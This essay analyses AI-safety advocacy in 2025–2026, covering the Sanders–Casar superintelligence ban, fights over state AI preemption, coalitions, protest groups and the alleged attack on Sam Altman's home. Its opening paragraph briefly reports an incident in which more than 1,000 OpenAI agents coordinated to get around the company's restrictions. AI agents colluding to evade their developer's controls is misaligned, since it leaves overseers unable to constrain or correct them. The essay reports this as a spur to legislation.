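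Events in the summer of 2026 probably mattered more. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, cites recent incidents as the reason for acting, including one in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents worked together to get around the company's restrictions. In Kingdon's terms, the incidents opened a policy window, and campaigners had already made the idea of a ban familiar.

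Cappelletti reports that a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind also endorsed the bill. The engineer warned that the most likely result of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Not all safety groups endorsed the bill. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

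### Objections and prospects

One objection is that the bill would ban much more than its title suggests. Besides superintelligence, it would prohibit developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system with even one of six listed "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), an article in a libertarian magazine, points out that the first trait is the ability to automate AI research or greatly speed it up. The sponsors said in their own press release that today's models can automate such research. If they are right, the bill would outlaw some existing products.

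This is a serious flaw if the sponsors want only to stop the next generation of AI. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and praised AI's potential in medicine. But a system that helps find new drugs may also be good at AI research, so the precursor rule could still ban it. Congress could fix this by setting a measurable threshold for each trait, though companies would then have a reason to make their models score just below it.

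The technology policy think tank ITIF (2026) called a ban on advances in AI a "profound mistake" because more capable systems could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. Supporters of the ban can reply that these benefits don't require superintelligence, but this is a weaker defense of the pause, which would also affect less powerful systems.

Others object that America would slow down while China would not. Sanders answered by comparing AI to nuclear weapons, on which Ronald Reagan negotiated with the Soviet Union. But the domestic ban and pause would not require an agreement with China first. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, opposed a mandatory pause on those terms.

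Cappelletti judged that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. If it has not passed when that Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors will have to introduce it again. Even with majority support in Congress, the bill would need either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses, and Trump told the United Nations in September that whoever wins the race for superintelligence "wins".

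Less demanding bills have a better chance of passing. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their plan, a Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal agency write voluntary guidelines for deploying AI agents, according to Common Dreams.

The ban has so far gone no further than public commitments by a few politicians, but it may still influence a narrower law. In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" to restrict recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI, and said that some Republicans might support it. The drafters would first have to define recursive self-improvement, which the September bill mentions only once and does not define.

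## Alliances and quarrels with the rest of civil society

Safety groups rarely pass or block a law alone. California's SB 53, for example, had three sponsors, one of which campaigns on economic inequality. Many other organisations worked on AI before the safety groups arrived, or took it up later for their own reasons. Besides the AI ethics groups and conservative populists, they include digital rights organisations that defend privacy, unions that want to protect jobs, parents' groups that want safer chatbots, and churches that worry about human dignity. Many residents also oppose data centres near their homes.

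### A thin field outside the rich countries

Washington and Brussels have plenty of such groups, but most of the world has few. CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society organisations, surveyed its members and received 293 responses. *Advocating for AI Accountability and Governance* reports that only 17% of respondents, about 50 organisations, tried to influence how others develop, use or regulate AI. About a third said they would like to, and nearly half did no such work.

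CIVICUS gives no date for the survey, but it interviewed experts in November 2025 and was still checking sources in May 2026. The respondents are not a random sample of the world's civil society, and organisations interested in AI were probably more willing to answer, so the true share may be below 17%.

Many respondents lacked money and expertise. One in Nigeria said the country had so few people able to audit AI systems that campaigners "cannot credibly challenge powerful deployers". Secrecy made this worse. About 45% complained that they could not find out when and how organisations were using AI, and 38% that developers did not explain how their systems worked. An Afghan organisation avoided AI advocacy partly for security reasons. Groups from poorer countries also struggle to attend international meetings because of travel costs, visa rules and the dominance of English.

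Funding can also depend on a group's opinions. Disha Verma of the Tech Global Institute told CIVICUS that funders in India pay well for work on guardrails and AI safety institutes, but lose interest when researchers ask whether the police or welfare offices need AI at all. This is one person's experience, but it may explain why some rights groups resent the money going to safety.

Groups with little money have still had some success. In Brazil, campaigners helped replace a weak AI bill favoured by industry with a stricter one, though Brazil had not yet adopted it when CIVICUS wrote *AI and Civil Society*. The paper recommends broader coalitions that include unions, artists, environmental movements and more groups from poorer countries.

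### Why ethics and safety groups split

The split between AI ethics and AI safety began partly as a disagreement about what goes wrong with AI. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes safety as a problem of control and ethics as a problem of justice. If a welfare office uses software to detect fraud, a safety researcher might ask whether the software reliably does what the office intended, while an ethics researcher might ask whether the office's aims are fair and who suffers when the software makes a mistake.

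Ethics researchers also complain that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms. Some engineers answer that demands for "justice" or "inclusivity" are too vague for them to know what to change in a model.

Money deepened the disagreement. In *Wired*, the ethics researcher Timnit Gebru attacked the influence of the safety field's effective altruist donors. Ethics researchers also clashed openly more often with the leading AI companies, where many safety researchers worked. Gebru left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. She says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned.

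Personal hostility is harder to measure, but it surely matters. Few people want to work with critics who link their ideas to eugenics, as Gebru and Émile Torres do.

Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from 12 AI conferences held between 2020 and 2025 to find out how separate the safety and ethics research communities are. They selected papers using 216 safety and ethics keywords, then had a language model remove irrelevant ones. Of the 6,442 papers left, about 45% matched only safety keywords, 46% only ethics keywords, and 9.5% both. Roytburg and Miller then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

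They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. If the two groups were equally large and people chose co-authors at random, the figure would be about 50%, so the divide is real. But 51% of these authors had used keywords from both fields, and the 83.1% does not seem to treat them as a separate group. The study also reports that 73.5% of safety authors' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics authors' collaborations were with their own side. For every collaboration across the divide, this implies about 2.77 within safety and 2.14 within ethics:

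(2.77 + 2.14) ÷ (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 83.1%

This matches the published total exactly, so the total can't include a third group. The calculation must have left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to a side. Either way, the headline figure doesn't show how many researchers work on both subjects.

Roytburg and Miller also conclude that contact between the fields depends on a few people, because the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest co-author chains linking the two fields. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of this concentration comes from the general shape of the network, in which a few people write papers with many others.

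Co-authorship is also a poor guide to whether campaign groups can cooperate, because a lobbyist who would never write a paper with an ethics researcher can still sign the same letter. *We are fighting a shared battle*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, argues that both sides should cooperate more often because similar measures would reduce the harms each fears. The fight over state AI laws gave both sides a reason to work together.

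### The moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's budget bill, which included a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. The provision had attracted so little attention that Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said she had voted for the bill without knowing about it.

Senate rules keep provisions that are mainly unrelated to the budget out of budget reconciliation bills. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, therefore turned the moratorium into a condition for receiving federal broadband money. Cruz said the condition applied only to $500 million of new funding. Opponents quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old Cruz Budget Reconciliation* (2025) replied that the wording put the whole $42 billion programme at risk. This gave them an argument for senators who cared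 about rural internet access but not about AI.

The opponents had little in common politically. The table draws on Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now*, CalMatters (2025), Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) and the groups' own accounts.

| Opponents | What they contributed |
|---|---|
| 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general | Objections from officials whose own powers were at stake |
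| State legislators from all 50 states | Examples of laws the moratorium would block |
| Conservative activists | Calls from Republican voters and direct access to Trump |
| Consumer and children's groups | Joint letters from more than 100 organisations |
| Teamsters, NAACP, National Association of Evangelicals | The support of large membership organisations |
| Safety groups | Help with organising, petitions and advertising |

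The moratorium nearly survived in a weaker form. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican and one of its main critics, agreed with Cruz to shorten it to five years and add some exemptions. Advocacy groups warned that Tennessee would still lose its protections for children and artists because of a loophole in the deal. The right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and others also contacted Blackburn's office in outrage, according to Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. Blackburn abandoned the deal and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing to remove the moratorium altogether. On 1 July the Senate did so by 99 votes to 1.

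The fight was closer than that result suggests. Brown and O'Brien report in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* that the head of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, said that only hours earlier the moratorium had seemed likely to survive. *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* argues that Republican leaders knew they had lost and preferred a nearly unanimous vote to one that revealed each senator's position. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats. Even with the votes of all 47 other senators, the moratorium's opponents needed four Republicans to remove it, because a tie would have left it in the bill.

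### Who deserves the credit

Since the outcome depended on a few Republicans, conservative opponents probably mattered most. The Associated Press's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban* describes weeks of pressure from Republican governors, lawmakers and think tanks. Mike Davis, a conservative activist, urged viewers of Bannon's show to call their senators, and says he texted Trump advising him to stay neutral. Adam Thierer, who first proposed the moratorium, called Republican hostility to Big Tech "the differentiating factor". Thierer was on the losing side and had no reason to flatter these activists, though blaming their hostility was also easier than admitting his proposal was flawed.

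Safety groups did useful work too. Americans for Responsible Innovation says it helped organise more than 130 advocacy groups and 260 state legislators, and gather over 25,000 petitions from voters. According to The Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2025), the Alliance for Secure AI planned advertisements on Fox News streaming and Newsmax to remind conservative viewers that politicians on their own side, including Cruz, had warned about AI.

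But Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* credits Demand Progress, a technology policy group, with organising more than 140 civil society groups. The two coalitions probably overlapped, so adding their numbers would count some members twice.

Safety groups were therefore one voice among many, and there is little sign that they were decisive. The contest was so close, however, that their work may still have helped win one of the necessary votes. Interviews with Blackburn's staff about which calls and arguments changed the senator's mind would be better evidence than any group's list of its activities.

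### From the defence bill to the executive order

Republican leaders tried again that autumn to block state AI laws, this time through the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. State attorneys general objected in a letter, and more than 270 state lawmakers made a similar appeal, according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025). The Washington Stand, a Christian conservative outlet, reported that the Republican governors of Florida and Arkansas also opposed the plan. On 2 December, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

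Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* explains why such different allies stayed together. They could all reject both proposals, which would have blocked state laws without replacing them with a serious federal law.

Trump then acted without Congress, so letters and phone calls to senators were of little use. On 11 December 2025 he signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also denied some broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous".

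Lawyers at digital rights groups were better placed to respond. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC made a similar argument in July 2026, when the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement suggesting that federal rules could override laws such as Colorado's AI Act.

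By then Colorado had weakened that act, which dealt mainly with discrimination by automated systems. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had sued over it. In May 2026, before any court ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a milder replacement based on notifying people. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have influenced legislators, but were probably not the only reason for the change, since Colorado had amended the act before.

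### What happened when Congress offered a federal law

The coalition became harder to hold together in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered federal safety rules in exchange for preemption. Their draft bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. It would also have required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and undergo independent audits, which SB 53 does not require.

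Safety groups were divided or undecided on the bipartisan draft. One told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI favoured the draft's audits but wanted states to keep leading, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The leaders of the American Federation of Teachers and a flight attendants' union gave the whole draft "a hard no".

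State legislators again defended their powers. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that 203 of them (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and an independent) asked Congress to remove the preemption clause. In Massachusetts, disability advocates, Common Cause and local chapters of the progressive network Indivisible urged Trahan to reconsider.

In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which left states free to make rules on child safety, privacy and consumer protection. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, then called the new bill the best proposal so far, according to an *ICYMI* from Trahan's office. A consumer group's support for a federal law on catastrophic risk is one of the clearest signs that the two camps can work together.

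Another release, Lori Trahan's office's *What They're Saying*, quotes praise from Encode and several policy institutes. Trahan's office chose the quotations, so they are weak evidence of how widespread support was. Some supporters also wanted changes. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing, asked Congress to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready.

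The narrower clause protected the safety groups' allies better than the safety groups, because it would still limit state rules on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. In November, Trahan instead proposed a "floor", which would let states keep any law that protects people more than the federal one. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were ten days, for example, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, but federal law would override California's usual 15-day deadline.

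It will not always be so easy to tell which law is stronger. One state might require fewer audits but impose larger fines, and somebody would have to decide whether its law was more protective. The bill was still in committee in late November, and Democrats were due to take control of the House in January 2027.

### Data centres and churches

By one count, more than 800 local groups in the United States oppose data centres. Safety groups did not start this campaign. On 3 November 2026 voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to CNBC's count, and the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B, a news site, reported that opponents worried about utility bills, water and air pollution.

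A company might satisfy these voters by moving a data centre to another county or paying for its own power supply, and still train the same model. Delays or cancellations would slow AI development significantly only if they happened in many places.

The two causes have some links. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, runs a website for people fighting data centres. On one page, *Fight Against Attempts to Block States from Regulating AI*, the institute urges legislators to resist preemption. Michael Moore, a Massachusetts state senator, raised both data centres and threats to state consumer protections with Trahan.

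Religious leaders also had their own reasons to get involved. Days after his election in May 2025, Pope Leo XIV said that he had chosen his name partly because AI was bringing a new industrial revolution. He devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI. In October 2026 he told AI scientists that people must keep control of decisions about life, freedom and the use of force, according to Catholic World News. He also called for institutions, especially international ones, to put ethical principles into practice. Safety groups want international rules too, but the Pope's interest in AI is not evidence that they persuaded him.

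American evangelicals disagree about AI. Steinhauser told Woolf that many object to it because they believe God gave humans a special place on Earth that nothing should take over. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's programme, called the attempt to build a mind greater than the human one "blasphemous". But a group of ministers who wrote to the White House in May 2025 wanted the AI revolution to speed up "responsibly". A campaign for a pause would probably win Allen's support but lose the ministers'.

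### Would a broad movement help?

Differences like these are central to *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), in which the policy writer Leicht argues against a mass movement. Leicht argues that most people who want AI regulation are not thinking about loss of control or misuse, so a popular campaign would have to recruit them through worries about jobs, inequality or the environment. Those worries could then take over the campaign.

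Leicht expects policy to suffer because safety experts keep changing their minds about what would help. A movement founded to stop training at the level of GPT-4, for example, would now be demanding something unworkable. Experts can drop such a demand quickly, but supporters who have marched for it may feel betrayed. Progress is also hard to see. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits by pointing to the number of deaths, but the risk of an AI catastrophe has no similar count.

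Leicht also fears that organised support will look fake. He thinks senators took the opposition to the moratorium seriously because they believed it came from ordinary voters. If donors had visibly built that opposition, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed it. He wrote that PauseAI's contribution had "paled dramatically" beside Bannon's, and he thought this had kept supporters from dismissing the opposition. He would rather see separate groups for young people, workers or artists, and gives Encode as a good example.

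The main reply is that lawmakers act only when there are voters who will notice and care. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues that one side has been organised at every stage of AI policymaking, while the public has not yet been. A good proposal without voters behind it can lose to a company with dozens of lobbyists. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* accepts that safety advocates may have to give up some control over their message to bring the public in.

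This reply is too strong as a general rule, because SB 53 passed without a mass movement demanding it. It fits the moratorium better, because senators heard from voters, governors and churches, and the opposition succeeded without everyone in it adopting the safety groups' beliefs. Americans for Responsible Innovation also did a good deal of coalition-building in 2025, which counts against the claim in *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* that almost no major safety organisation had done any.

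Leicht's warning applies more to writing a law than to stopping one. The moratorium's opponents only had to agree to oppose it, and they began to disagree when Trahan and Obernolte offered them a detailed bill. But the disagreement also improved the bill from the allies' point of view, and Leicht himself called the FRONTIER Act "actually worth going for". His fear of capture would look better founded if unions or populists made safety groups give up the audits to keep the coalition together.

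## Protest, civil disobedience and violence

PauseAI, the largest group that protests mainly about the risks of advanced AI, says it spent less than $600,000 between its founding in May 2023 and the summer of 2026. The Center for AI Policy spent about that much in four and a half months. PauseAI's first protest, outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, attracted about five people. It now has groups in more than 15 countries, and around 200 people a month apply to volunteer.

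PauseAI US, led by Holly Elmore, is a separate organisation. Both groups allow only lawful protest, and Elmore says hers vets volunteers and tightly controls its message.

The protest wing also depends on the movement's bigger organisations. Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that the Future of Life Institute is PauseAI's largest funder. In mid-2026 PauseAI had enough money to last until October and said it needed $300,000 a year just to keep its executive team. It was still holding rallies in November.

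### Stop AI and the hunger strikes

Stop AI began as a split from PauseAI. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter wanted to use civil disobedience. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. The two men founded Stop AI in 2024, and its members blocked the doors of OpenAI's San Francisco offices until police arrested some of them.

For these protesters, an arrest can be part of the campaign, because a trial gives them another chance to be heard. In November 2025 a member of Stop AI's legal defence team served OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre, and the stunt made national news. But protesters can also end up in jail, as Reichstadter did that December for allegedly violating a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI.

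Several activists also went on hunger strike in 2025. Reichstadter fasted outside Anthropic's headquarters, and the filmmaker Michaël Trazzi spent a week without food outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. Transformer notes that climate activists had used hunger strikes to pressure governments, whereas these strikers targeted the companies. Trazzi had been frustrated by a short PauseAI protest and thought campaigners had to come every day and be "actually annoying". The strikes attracted press attention, but no leading company stopped developing AI.

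A hunger strike needs only one person, which is a practical advantage for a small movement. Elmore has said that PauseAI US's protests are often very small because people who truly understand the issue "tend to not like protesting".

### Turnout in 2026

| Date | Event | Organisers | Reported turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | March past AI companies' offices, London | PauseAI, Pull the Plug and others | About 300 |
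| 17 September | Stop the AI Race rally, San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | About two dozen |
| 20 October | Walkout in 50 US cities and campuses | Irreplaceable and partners | About two dozen outside OpenAI |
| 21 November | Rally for a pause | PauseAI | About 1,000 |
| 5 December | March Against the Machines, London | Extinction Rebellion, Pull the Plug | Hundreds |

The British branch of PauseAI says attendance at its protests has doubled roughly every seven months. Starting from 300 people in February, that rate would predict about 730 by late November:

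300 × 2^(9/7) ≈ 730

*Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) gives a higher figure of 1,000 for a November rally. But Mills writes for a small news site and does not say where the rally took place, so it may not have been part of the British series of protests. About half of the February marchers came with Pull the Plug, which campaigns against harms AI already causes.

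PauseAI's British branch hopes to eventually bring a million people to Westminster. If attendance kept doubling every seven months from 1,000, this would take ten doublings, or almost six years. The branch expects a serious AI accident to make attendance grow faster.

American protests were smaller. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) reports about two dozen people outside the technology conference in September. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reports a similar number outside OpenAI during October's national walkout. If each of the walkout's 50 locations had drawn two dozen people, the total would have been about 1,200, though turnout surely varied.

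The walkout's organiser, Irreplaceable, had existed only since August. Its founders include climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national unions. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists Women's March, National Nurses United and the climate group Sunrise Movement among its partners. One sign outside OpenAI read "Water For People, Not Data Centers", and data centres' energy use was a major theme of the December march in London. These organisations could bring far more people to AI protests than PauseAI can, but many of those people would not be marching about superintelligence.

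### Does protest work for AI?

PauseAI expects news coverage of a march to show privately worried people that they are not alone, as the open letters did. Some of them will then join, and lawmakers will eventually see enough organised voters to make supporting a pause politically safe. When PauseAI held a conference at the European Parliament in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the Parliament, agreed with the group but asked for more public support.

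There is stronger evidence that protests attract press coverage than that they bring in volunteers. The BBC and *MIT Technology Review* covered the February march, and other newspapers used pictures of its placards. PauseAI is recruiting volunteers, but it has not published figures showing how many joined because of a protest. The sociologist Doug McAdam studied people who applied to join Freedom Summer, a dangerous civil rights campaign in Mississippi in 1964. The main differences between those who went and those who withdrew were their ties to other participants and their experience of activism, rather than how strongly they believed in the cause. A news report about a march may therefore persuade someone to sign a petition, but probably not to risk arrest.

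No safety protest has clearly changed an AI law or a lawmaker's vote. PauseAI's British branch proposed and helped to organise a parliamentary debate on AI safety in December 2025, and drafted some of the speeches. But this was lobbying, which the branch might have managed without any marches.

Social Change Lab is more optimistic. Its report *AI is on the march. Is the AI safety movement ready?* (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025) describes the civil society response to AI as small, concentrated in rich countries, and split between people worried about present harms and those worried about extinction. It recommends more coordination and more money for public mobilisation. According to Transformer, the report also says that most advocacy has been slow, led by experts and "disconnected from broader public energy".

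The report is a useful account of the movement's weaknesses, but weak evidence that a bigger movement would succeed. It says only that social movements "may be particularly well-suited" to AI because the technology changes quickly and affects so many parts of life, and that civic safety work gets less than 0.1% of global AI funding. That figure reflects the size of the AI industry more than how much money campaigners need. Social Change Lab also stands to benefit from the conclusion, since it seeks grants to study how to mobilise people.

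### When radicals help moderates

A confrontational group can fail to achieve its own goals and still help its more moderate allies. Radicals can raise or lower support for moderates, which researchers call the radical flank effect. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab gave Transformer the example of Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads in 2021 to demand better-insulated homes. The public disliked the roadblocks, and the group itself said it had failed. But Rogers argues that the protests helped moderate groups win policy changes by making insulation a much more prominent issue. Energy prices were also rising sharply at the time, which gave politicians another strong reason to take an interest in insulation.

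Experiments can separate the effect of radicals from such events. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. The researchers kept the description of a moderate group the same and varied what participants read about a more radical group in the same movement.

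Participants supported the moderates more when the radicals used tactics such as property destruction or violence, because they saw the moderates as less radical by comparison and identified with them more. Radical demands did not have this effect, possibly because people blame an illegal act on whoever commits it but assume that everyone in a movement shares its goals. An extreme demand might make the moderates look extreme too.

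Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 1,400 British adults before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway, the M25, for several days in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

A rise of 2.6 percentage points is small, and the study had no comparison group that missed the protest. The UN climate summit in Egypt took place at the same time and could have raised support for environmental groups by itself. The two studies aren't fully independent either, because Simpson worked on both. Still, their results are consistent, and neither study found that radicals damaged the moderates.

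The radicals who produce this effect may lose support themselves. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff found that extreme protests, such as blocking a motorway, reduced support for the movements that used them.

If these results apply to AI, Stop AI's blockades might make PauseAI look moderate, but its demand for a permanent ban would do little to help. The blockades would have this effect only if people could tell the two groups apart. The British public has known Friends of the Earth for decades, whereas PauseAI and Stop AI are new, have similar names, and once shared members. Someone who hears that "anti-AI activists" blocked a door may think less of both groups.

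### The lockdown at OpenAI

In November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place. According to Goldman, callers had told police that Kirchner, the Stop AI co-founder, was threatening to go to the company's offices and "murder people". Kirchner had allegedly assaulted Matthew Hall, one of the group's leaders, during an internal dispute, and reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. Stop AI expelled him, and he disappeared days later. The group then warned OpenAI and the police because members feared he might attack the company.

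No attack took place, and Kirchner was still missing in July 2026. His intentions are unknown, because the public account comes from the callers and his former colleagues. The incident still damaged Stop AI, whose founders were both gone by the end of 2025. It also shows that a rule against violence can work as intended without protecting a group's reputation, since Stop AI's own warning helped put its name in the headlines.

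### The attacks on Sam Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home in San Francisco and set fire to an outside gate. Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. The Associated Press's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that he allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters less than an hour later, hit the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. Nobody was hurt, and police arrested him at the headquarters. They said he was carrying kerosene and a document about AI.

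The document is the strongest evidence of a motive. According to the federal complaint, it discussed "our impending extinction" and threatened Altman. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that it also appeared to name other AI company heads. If the complaint is accurate, fear of AI was at least part of the reason for the attack.

The defence puts more weight on his mental health. In ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), his lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time. In Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, she accuses prosecutors of turning a vandalism case into an attempted murder case. He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder, and in July a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August. He could have been psychotic and also believed that AI would cause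 human extinction, so the court could accept much of both accounts.

Police also considered whether he had help, and were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout, according to Maxwell (2026) in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*. The call doesn't show that she knew about any plan.

Two days after the fire, gunfire hit Altman's home. Police arrested two people who allegedly fired from a car, but *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home struck by gunfire* (Shapiro, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether they had deliberately targeted the house. Without evidence of a motive, this incident should not count as an attack by opponents of AI.

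### Links to the campaign groups

Moreno-Gama had used both groups' online forums. According to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), he joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators considered one ambiguous and gave him a warning. In a December 2025 post that Goldman quotes, he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act."

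PauseAI says he never held a role, joined a campaign or attended an event. Stop AI says he asked on its forum, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" and stopped posting when the answer was a firm yes.

These are the groups' own accounts, and both groups had an obvious reason to play down the connection, but investigators could check the accounts against the forums' records. PauseAI also volunteered the embarrassing detail that one of its moderators had begun deleting the suspect's messages after the attack, before colleagues realised they might be evidence. Nothing public suggests that either group encouraged the attack or knew about it beforehand.

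Both groups condemned it, and PauseAI banned him from its server. The Future of Life Institute called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). Altman wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified", but asked people to calm their rhetoric and tactics.

### Do warnings about extinction cause violence?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the critic who writes *AI Panic*, told Goldman that apocalyptic language can radicalise young, anxious people even if nobody calls for violence. She argued that if prominent people keep saying everyone is about to die, some listener will eventually conclude that extreme action is justified. She did not accuse Elmore of advocating violence.

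PauseAI answers that peaceful groups make violence less likely by giving frightened people something useful to do. Without these groups, it says, desperate people would act alone, with nobody urging restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, made the same argument to Goldman. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned that ignoring people's concerns can feed resentment. He also said it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups.

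The April case doesn't settle this dispute. The document's alleged reference to extinction fits Weiss-Blatt's argument, since the suspect seems to have shared the movement's central fear. But he could have learned about it from books, news reports or AI company executives, several of whom have signed warnings about extinction. PauseAI's argument has a problem too, because the suspect had access to its peaceful community for two years and, if the charges are true, this did not stop him. However, there is no way to count how many other people such a community has kept from violence.

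Vetting volunteers misses the many people who hear a group's message but never volunteer. If one in a million people who heard a warning about extinction became dangerous as a result, a campaign that reached 20 million people would produce 20 dangerous people, few of whom would ever apply to join. (The rate is invented, and the true one could be zero.) Groups have more control over what they say than over who hears it. They can describe the danger honestly without treating individual executives as the enemy or implying that ordinary politics has already failed.

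### Effects on opinion and policy

The attack's most immediate effect was to draw attention away from the group's work. Elmore was travelling to Washington for a demonstration on Capitol Hill and meetings with members of Congress when it happened, and she had to spend part of that week answering questions about a man she said had little to do with her group.

There is little sign that the attack did lasting damage to the wider cause. Americans gave AI a higher priority that autumn than they had before it, and British parliamentarians still signed the September letter against superintelligence. Seven months after the attack, PauseAI held what it called its largest rally.

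These trends can't show what would have happened without the violence. Concern about AI was also rising for other reasons, which could have hidden a loss of support for the groups themselves. Detecting such a loss would require polling on PauseAI or Stop AI from both before and after April, and none seems to exist.

The radical flank experiments don't show that the attack on Altman's home helped moderates either. Participants read about two clearly separate groups in a familiar movement, and nobody had tried to kill a named person. Months before the attack, Rogers herself warned that violence can make a whole movement feel "tarnished".

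## Watching and pressing the companies directly

Protesters who blocked OpenAI's doors gained no legal power over the company, but state attorneys general have some because they enforce consumer protection law and supervise charities, and OpenAI began as a charity. Advocates who want a company to change without a new law therefore often look for evidence that it broke its promises and take it to an official, a judge or the press.

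In February 2026 an AI watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). SB 53 makes a company publish a safety framework, which outsiders can compare with its conduct, but a watchdog still has to persuade the attorney general to seek a penalty.

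### The campaign over OpenAI's structure

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit meant to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefited humanity. It added a commercial subsidiary in 2019 to raise money, but the non-profit stayed in charge. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must balance a public purpose against its shareholders' interests. The corporation would run the business, while the non-profit would do charitable work in fields such as health care and education.

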